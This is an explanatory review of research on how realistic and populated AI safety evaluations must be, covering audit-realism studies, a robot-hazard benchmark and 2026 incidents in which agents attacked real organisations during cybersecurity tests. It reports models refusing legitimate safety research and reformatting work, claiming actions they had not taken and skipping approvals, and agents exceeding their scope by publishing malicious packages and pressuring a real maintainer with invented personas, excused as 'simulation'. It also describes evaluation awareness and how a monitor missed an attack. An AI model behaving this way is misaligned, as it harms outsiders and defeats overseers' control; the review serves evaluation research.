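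Those other tasks gave the model a chance to sabotage research. It worked as an assistant inside an AI company on jobs such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself. In some versions, that model was the assistant itself. The tested models could still tell these simulations from real sessions, often because the work was unusually sensitive. In the same scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5 per cent of cases without reasoning and 36.3 per cent with it, compared with 12.7 and 17.1 per cent for the Opus preview.

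Souly and colleagues point out that this kind of suspicion does not necessarily make a test invalid. If an agent would be equally suspicious when given the same sensitive job in a real laboratory, the test still represents what it would do there. But nobody can check this until agents do such jobs in real laboratories.

None of the four models sabotaged anything. An automatic judge flagged a few runs, but those that people reviewed were all false alarms. The study therefore can't show whether a more convincing setting raises or lowers the rate of sabotage. A model might also sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it.

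In the simulation, the Opus preview and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research that they considered inappropriate. During the project, Sonnet 4.5 also twice refused to help the researchers with their actual work, once when asked only to reformat descriptions of the scenarios. Two cases are too few to confirm the simulated refusal rate, but they show that the refusals were not just a response to a fictional laboratory.

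In one variation, a simulated user worked alongside the model in some runs, while in others the model worked alone, receiving only tool results and a standard notice if it stopped too early. The models mentioned tests about equally often in both versions. This comes close to changing the number of people from one to none, but neither version produced any sabotage, so there was no difference in harm to measure.

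### More convincing audits find different failures

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in the more recent *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, did find that measured safety changed with realism. They use extra computation for each move by the auditor, the model that plays everyone except the agent. The auditor writes four drafts of its next message or tool result. In each of two rounds, a copy of the model under test criticises every draft and the auditor revises it. The copy then compares the drafts in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the audit continues with the one most like real use.

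To measure the effect, the researchers showed the copy an audit and a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the audit half the time. They used 149 scenarios, with these results:

| Model under test | Audit judged more realistic, ordinary Petri | After refinement | Score for concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
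| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

The models also voiced suspicion less often, though GPT-5.5 had rarely done so before. Ahlqvist and colleagues read the audits and found that refinement had made all of them longer, more gradual and less blatant, and that the models were reacting differently to the new situations. If only awareness had changed, the results might have suggested that suspicion had made Claude and Gemini behave better and GPT-5.5 behave worse.

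In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 lost marks largely for taking drastic, unrequested steps, such as emailing a regulator. It did this when it had found documented wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to stand down, and could not reach a human. The refined audits never produced these three conditions together, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels instead.

Sonnet 4.6 refused harmful requests in ordinary audits, where the harm was obvious. In the audits refined for realism, a plausible person asked for something harmful in the middle of routine work, and the model often went along, even after noticing the problem in its own reasoning. Opus 4.8 sometimes claimed to have done things it hadn't, or skipped an approval that the more realistic instructions required.

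Including a human the agent can reach provides the best hint in these studies that the people in a setting affect an agent's conduct. An agent that can take a problem to a manager has less reason to write to a regulator. But refinement also removed the blunt order and made the wrongdoing less obvious. Restoring these features one at a time would show whether the manager's presence changed the agent's behavior.

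Making an audit more realistic can also stop it from testing what its designer intended. With GPT-5.5, the score for keeping to the intended scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73, mostly because the suggestions it made as critic steered the auditor away from that scenario. For example, if a scenario is about hiding evidence and the critic objects that no real manager would write such an email, the auditor may remove the temptation to hide evidence along with the clumsy wording. The model is then less likely to suspect a test because the scenario no longer tests that behaviour. This doesn't fully explain GPT-5.5's results, since its score for concerning behaviour also fell in audits that had kept to their scenario.

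The other technique in the study changes only the software around the agent. The researchers put each model inside a real coding program, such as Claude Code or Google's Gemini CLI, and intercepted its messages so that the auditor could still invent the results. In coding scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 judged the audit more realistic 21 per cent of the time, up from 9 per cent. Concerning behaviour rose slightly for most models and fell slightly for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The clearest rise was in Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 0.31 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stated awareness hardly changed, so it can't explain Gemini's rise.

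Ahlqvist and colleagues also repeated the UK institute's check with 50 real coding sessions. Even with the task held fixed, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 preferred the audit less than 20 per cent of the time, whichever single technique the researchers used. The older models in the UK study were close to chance. Newer models may be better at spotting simulations, although the two studies also differed in their software and prompts. Language models scored the concerning behaviour, and nobody checked their judgements against human ones.

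### Fewer nudges

In other work, more realism has made a model look much safer. Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar built Gram, a framework similar to Petri, in 2026 to audit Gemini agents. According to Ahlqvist and colleagues, who cite this work, measured sabotage fell to near zero with more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave.

In the UK institute's study, the auditor had instructions to find misalignment and to convince the model that the task was against its interests. These instructions sometimes led the auditor to distort harmless tasks. For example, a task about improving a model's mathematics became one about solving pupils' homework for them instead of teaching them, and models sometimes refused it. When the researchers removed the instructions, refusals fell for Sonnet 4.5 and rose slightly for the Opus preview.

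Removing nudges corrects an inflated sabotage rate if no real user would ever press an agent to sabotage a project, but it hides a real danger if one user in a thousand would. A near-zero result is good evidence that Gemini agents rarely commit sabotage unprompted in settings like Gram's, but it doesn't show how they respond to a user who urges them on. The description attributes the fall in sabotage to realism and fewer nudges together, and doesn't mention a change in the number of people.

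### When a model suspects a test

The direct evidence that awareness makes a model look safer comes from work on robots. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave six models eleven tasks in which an instruction that sounds harmless would cause harm because of something in the scene. In one, somebody wants a knife moved off a chopping board, but the only free space is a child's toy box. In another, the robot is asked to mix two stock solutions that turn out to be bleach and hydrochloric acid. The safe response is to decline and tell a person.

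Each task came in six versions, ranging from a chat about an imagined robot to control of a simulated robot arm, and the clue to the hazard was available in all six. Models acted unsafely in 14 per cent of chats and 47 per cent of runs with the arm. The whole increase came from the three open-weight models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's unsafe rate rose from 2 to 80 per cent, while the overall rate for the three closed models hardly changed. For some models, therefore, a chat test badly understates the danger.

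DeepSeek acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which its reasoning showed that it suspected an evaluation, and in 39 per cent of the others. The other two open models also acted unsafely less often when their reasoning showed this suspicion. Alt infers that, if this pattern holds generally, tests in simulation will understate how often physical agents act unsafely in deployment.

The mix of settings may explain part of the gap. Where reasoning was visible, models suspected a test in 19 per cent of episodes that consisted of a single answer and only 6 per cent of those with continuous control. Across all six models, behaviour was unsafe in 21 per cent of single-answer episodes and 43 per cent of continuous-control episodes. If the comparison combines both kinds, these differences would produce a gap of about 5 points even if suspicion had no effect on behaviour. They could explain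 more than 5 points for DeepSeek, whose behaviour changed far more between chat and robot arm.

Even if suspicion caused the entire gap, it would lower the overall measured rate by only 3 points. With suspicion in a fifth of episodes, the rate would be 0.2 × 24 + 0.8 × 39 = 36 per cent, compared with 39 per cent without suspicion. The effect would be larger if many episodes were counted as unsuspecting only because the model's output didn't mention its suspicion.

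Suspicion can also fail to prevent harm if a model tries to please the examiner but guesses wrongly what the examiner wants. In one bleach episode, DeepSeek reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse. It then decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured.

In early versions of the benchmark, models that encountered a hazard right away often suspected they were being tested. Alt therefore put one or two ordinary jobs before the hazard, as in a real shift. An office simulation could do the same with routine emails. These additions make temptations less frequent in the agent's working day, but they don't add people who can reply.

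The only person who can reply in SayDo is the robot's operator, who follows a script and insists up to three times if a model declines. A test that stopped at the first refusal would have missed 41 per cent of the unsafe episodes. With continuous control, Claude Fable 5.2 obeyed the original dangerous instruction in only 2 of 220 episodes, but gave in to the operator in another 54. Its unsafe rate therefore rose from about 1 per cent before the operator insisted to 25 per cent afterwards. The two GPT models never gave in. A replay that ends with the model's next reply would catch Claude's weakness only if the conversation happened to be cut after a user had insisted.

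In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail tests, the agent's mailbox contained both a threat, Kyle's plan to wipe the agent, and a means of resisting it, news of Kyle's affair. Few real mailboxes would contain both, so the blackmail rate shows what models did in that situation, not how often they would blackmail anyone at work. Anthropic (2026) writes that its newer simulations, run in summer 2026 on models from six companies, describe what happens when researchers "actively look for substantial agentic misalignment". Such a search can show that a failure is possible, and a low failure rate in ordinary offices wouldn't contradict that finding.

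Sorting the blackmail runs by whether the model wrote that the scenario was real wouldn't by itself show how much awareness matters, because the model's decision could affect what it wrote. A model already likely to choose blackmail might reason only about the plan and never mention whether Kyle exists, while one about to refuse might produce reasons to doubt that he does. A better experiment would run the same scenario with and without the clues that arouse suspicion, and compare all the runs of each version.

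### Who was present

| Study | People who can reply during a run | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* | None after the cut; one real user before it | The source of the conversations, the model and the tools |
| Souly and colleagues | One simulated user, or none | Tools, instructions and tasks; whether a user was present |
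| Ahlqvist and colleagues | Whoever the auditor plays | Wording, pace and tools; sometimes whether a human was in reach |
| Alt | One scripted operator | The form of the task, from chat to robot arm |

None of these four studies was designed to vary the number of people, and none varied density. The large effects they report come from changes in tools, wording, tasks and the way an agent acts, or from letting one person insist. Any of these could change measured safety in a simulated office even if the number of staff stayed the same. A developer who adds twenty colleagues and rewrites the prompts at the same time won't know which change affected the result.

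Records of real use avoid the problem of awareness. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looks for misbehaviour in 8,600 real transcripts, some of them from a public dataset called SWE-chat. The people in such records are real throughout and respond to what the agent actually did. If the records also showed how many people each job involved, researchers could compare misbehaviour in jobs with one person and jobs with ten. Jobs with more people would probably also be harder, so the comparison would be weaker evidence than an experiment, but it would need no simulated people.

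## Incidents in which agents met real people and systems during tests

In July 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered that AI agents had attacked real targets during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Both organisations ran the models without the filters that normally block help with cyberattacks. Several agents mistook real surroundings for artificial ones or for part of the exercise, whereas evaluators usually worry that an agent will notice that its surroundings are artificial.

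### Companies outside the exercise

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers six of the 141,006 runs that the company reviewed, in which Claude models gained access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but not which systems they were allowed to attack. The models did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests.

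Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't find the flag on its assigned target. It came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one in the test, and attacked it in four runs. In its reasoning, the model described the website and its users as real. Anthropic later replayed one of these runs and questioned the model at various points. The model said the company was real 89 per cent of the time, and said it had permission to be there 75 per cent of the time. So it had recognised that the people were real, but assumed they were taking part in the test.

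Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, expecting a fictional company to install it. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used one security firm's login details to enter the firm's database. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the registry was real. It then argued that it must be in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which was correct. When automated scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors.

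The test software shut down an internal research model's target on schedule. The model ran a long series of checks on whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. It mistook neighbouring computers for other contestants' targets, broke into one, and stopped only when it recognised a real company's name.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in test records that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, but the command to give up didn't work. It eventually broke into a machine belonging to someone outside the test. It treated the machine as part of the exercise, though it never called its surroundings simulated.

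### A maintainer taken for a character

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed.

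In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

In its notes, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas". Järviniemi and colleagues, who investigated the case for AISI, asked the model whether the maintainer was real and examined its arguments. Most often, it argued that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. It also argued that the maintainer had to be involved in the exercise because a responsible exercise would never target an uninvolved person. This assumes that the attack was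 part of the exercise, which was in doubt.

### Misleading tests and biased reasoning

At first, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had given the models false information about the internet. By the end of August, it had concluded that the models had also shown motivated reasoning and recklessness. They had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

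Anthropic still held that the test set-up had contributed. The false statement that the models had no internet access may have made them doubt that the systems they reached were real, and the shared company name made the limits of the exercise less clear. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new instruction still applies if somebody misconfigures the network, when the old wording would be false and give the agent a reason to dismiss whatever it finds online.

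The set-up is a better explanation for why a model might begin with the wrong idea than for why it kept that idea. To investigate this, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result that the model had received during its attack, one at a time and without the context. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the attack, the model clearly acknowledged such evidence after only 1 per cent of its actions. The figures for the research model, while it was deliberating about the internet, were 66 and 31 per cent.

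The company also reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. When Mythos 5 was given stronger signs that the target was real just before it committed to publishing the package, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. It went ahead with publishing in about 45 per cent of runs either way. When told explicitly that the registry's host was live on the public internet, it did not use that route, but in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

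A reminder of which systems were in scope also worked, but its effect weakened within a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40 per cent of the time if the reminder had come three turns earlier. Opus 4.7 responded more to a lack of permission than to signs that the company was real. A record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference, but a note from the operator prohibiting access stopped it completely.

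These reruns also undermined a hopeful early observation by Anthropic, that its most recent model had stopped once it recognised a real company. When the researchers replayed that moment and let the model take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of runs.

### Re-creating the attack

Järviniemi and colleagues used simulation to find out how much evidence would have made Mythos 5 leave the maintainer alone. On a long task, an agent periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers edited Mythos 5's summary from just before it submitted the harmful code, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another language model wrote the results of Mythos 5's actions, so nothing reached the real internet.

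The researchers first replaced words that presented real people as simulated, such as "personas". They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the accounts had existed before the exercise or that the attack would affect real people. For each model, they ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

When asked directly, Mythos 5 needed about four clarifications before it usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But when allowed to work, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. After a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" was added, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

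Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. The other models were continuing an attack that Mythos 5 had begun, so the experiment can't show how often they would have started one.

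As its attack went on, Mythos 5 became more likely to answer that the maintainer was simulated. Opus 5 then reviewed the new information Mythos 5 had gathered in 25 of these runs. It judged that the information was evidence against any connection between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, and evidence for a connection in only one.

The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is an unlikely cause. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured reasoning that allows a task to continue, but they acknowledge that their evidence is indirect.

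### One hundred simulated challenges

The researchers then tested eight models in 100 simulated security challenges. Each run began with a summary of failed attempts, and the agent could reach people outside its task, such as open-source maintainers. This test included GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers had left out of the main comparison of re-creations because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust its results there.

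| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider | Stated that its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

Most models considered in more than half of their runs whether internet services such as GitHub, a code-sharing site, were simulated. But every model except Astra said more often that the services were real than that they were simulated, and many runs contained both claims.

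The table shows no simple relationship between simulation awareness and misbehaviour. Mythos 5 attacked nearly twice as often as Astra, although it rarely stated that its tool results were fabricated. The two could still be related within each model, and Anthropic found signs of this in its own simulated security exercises. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of those runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had expressed a belief that something was fake.

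In 24 per cent of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the model believed that the computers and networks were real but that the people were bots or actors. A model can therefore doubt that people are real without doubting that systems are. However, the people in these exercises were in fact simulated, and the model may have used its doubts to excuse an attack it would have made anyway.

Järviniemi and colleagues explain that their results could overstate or understate how readily models would attack in the real world. Some models may have attacked more readily because they were aware of the simulation, while others may have held back because they were aware of an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, while the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. The newer models' lower attack rates may therefore reflect better detection of tests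 instead of better behaviour.

Practical obstacles probably lowered some of the rates too. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because an attack was difficult, not because it was wrong. Opus 4.8 also reached its context limit before the test was due to end in 153 of its 200 runs.

The design of a simulation can matter as much as the model. Opus 5 did something severely harmful in 31 per cent of Anthropic's runs, but tried to deliver harmful code in only 1 per cent of AISI's runs. The figures differ partly because Anthropic's includes acts such as faking an identity. Anthropic also used an automated auditor that tried to provoke misbehaviour.

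Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model describes its surroundings as simulated, because models sometimes describe real settings that way too. They cite OpenAI's figure of 0.76 per cent for simulation awareness in the company's internal use of a model.

### Whether practice among simulated people carries over

An agent that has trained almost entirely among simulated people might learn to assume that people in general are simulated. Anthropic suggests something similar about settings. Because many of its training environments are simulations, its models may lean towards that conclusion whenever they are uncertain. Bayes' rule shows how much difference this could make:

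odds of real after evidence = odds of real before × P(evidence if real) / P(evidence if simulated)

Suppose 1 in 100 of an agent's past settings was real, and it now sees evidence that is 50 times as likely in a real setting as in a simulated one. The odds that the setting is real rise from 1:99 to 50:99, a probability of about 34 per cent. An agent that started from even odds would reach 98 per cent on the same evidence. The first agent has weighed the evidence correctly, but a 34 per cent chance of harming a real person should be more than enough to stop it.

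Anthropic found that in about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. In one episode, it bought a ticket with a fictional colleague's credit card, reasoning that this was a sandbox anyway. An agent that did the same in a real office would be spending somebody's money. Most of this evidence concerns fake websites and applications, so little can be inferred from it about simulated people who can reply.

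Other findings fit motivated reasoning better. These excuses became rarer, not more common, as Mythos 5's training went on. During the package incident, the model became less likely to acknowledge real effects as evidence of them accumulated, whereas an assumption left over from training should have weakened. In one replay, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead despite that chance, it lowered the estimate to 1 or 2 per cent, although it had received no new information about the target.

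The models may also have persisted for reasons unrelated to whether anyone seemed real. Some had an impossible task and no working way to abandon it. Mythos 5's final training also left out some environments that reward a model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocks a task. Anthropic had worried that these environments made the model lazy, and now thinks that removing them was a mistake. A version with more of this training averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. Faulty scoring in other training environments may also have contributed.

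Habit and motivated reasoning would both lead a model to call real people simulated when attacking them would help with its task, so the direction of its errors can't by itself distinguish the two. An evaluator could separate them by reversing the incentive. Suppose an agent needs a real customer's approval to finish a job, and it isn't clear whether the customer who replies is real. An agent that habitually assumes people are simulated would still doubt the customer, while one that reasons towards finishing its task would accept the customer as real on weak evidence. Consenting participants could play half the customers, with the rest simulated, so that the evaluator would know which were real.

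That test would show how a model reasons, but not whether exposure to simulated people caused it to reason that way. To find out, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same tasks with the same scoring. One copy would encounter only simulated people, while the other would encounter consenting human participants in some episodes. The developer could then compare how the copies treat a stranger's minor request, such as holding a parcel until Friday, both when ignoring it saves the agent work and when it doesn't. If exposure to simulated people teaches agents to discount people, the first copy should ignore the stranger more often, even when doing so saves it no work.

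### From incidents to rates

The incidents show that a model can deceive and pressure a real person without being told to. They also exposed gaps in pre-release testing, and Anthropic is now adding runs of thousands of turns, impossible tasks and settings with several agents to its tests. One of its monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. When the monitor saw the model's reasoning, it concluded that nothing real was at stake and flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed.

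Incident counts are a poor basis for estimating rates, including how often a deployed agent would attack a stranger. In its first report, Anthropic found attacks in 6 of 141,006 runs (0.004 per cent), while AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 (8.2 per cent), a rate nearly 2,000 times as high. Anthropic counted every run in which the model might have obtained internet access, whereas AISI provided access deliberately. AISI's ten runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents reused its accounts.

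The reports also can't show whether the number of people made a difference, because neither organisation varied it. Anthropic's agents worked for 10 to 34 hours without a message from anyone, and a colleague might have stopped them. But when Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a command for abandoning a broken task, the model used it every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone. The lack of a way to abandon the task may therefore have mattered more than the lack of contact with other people.
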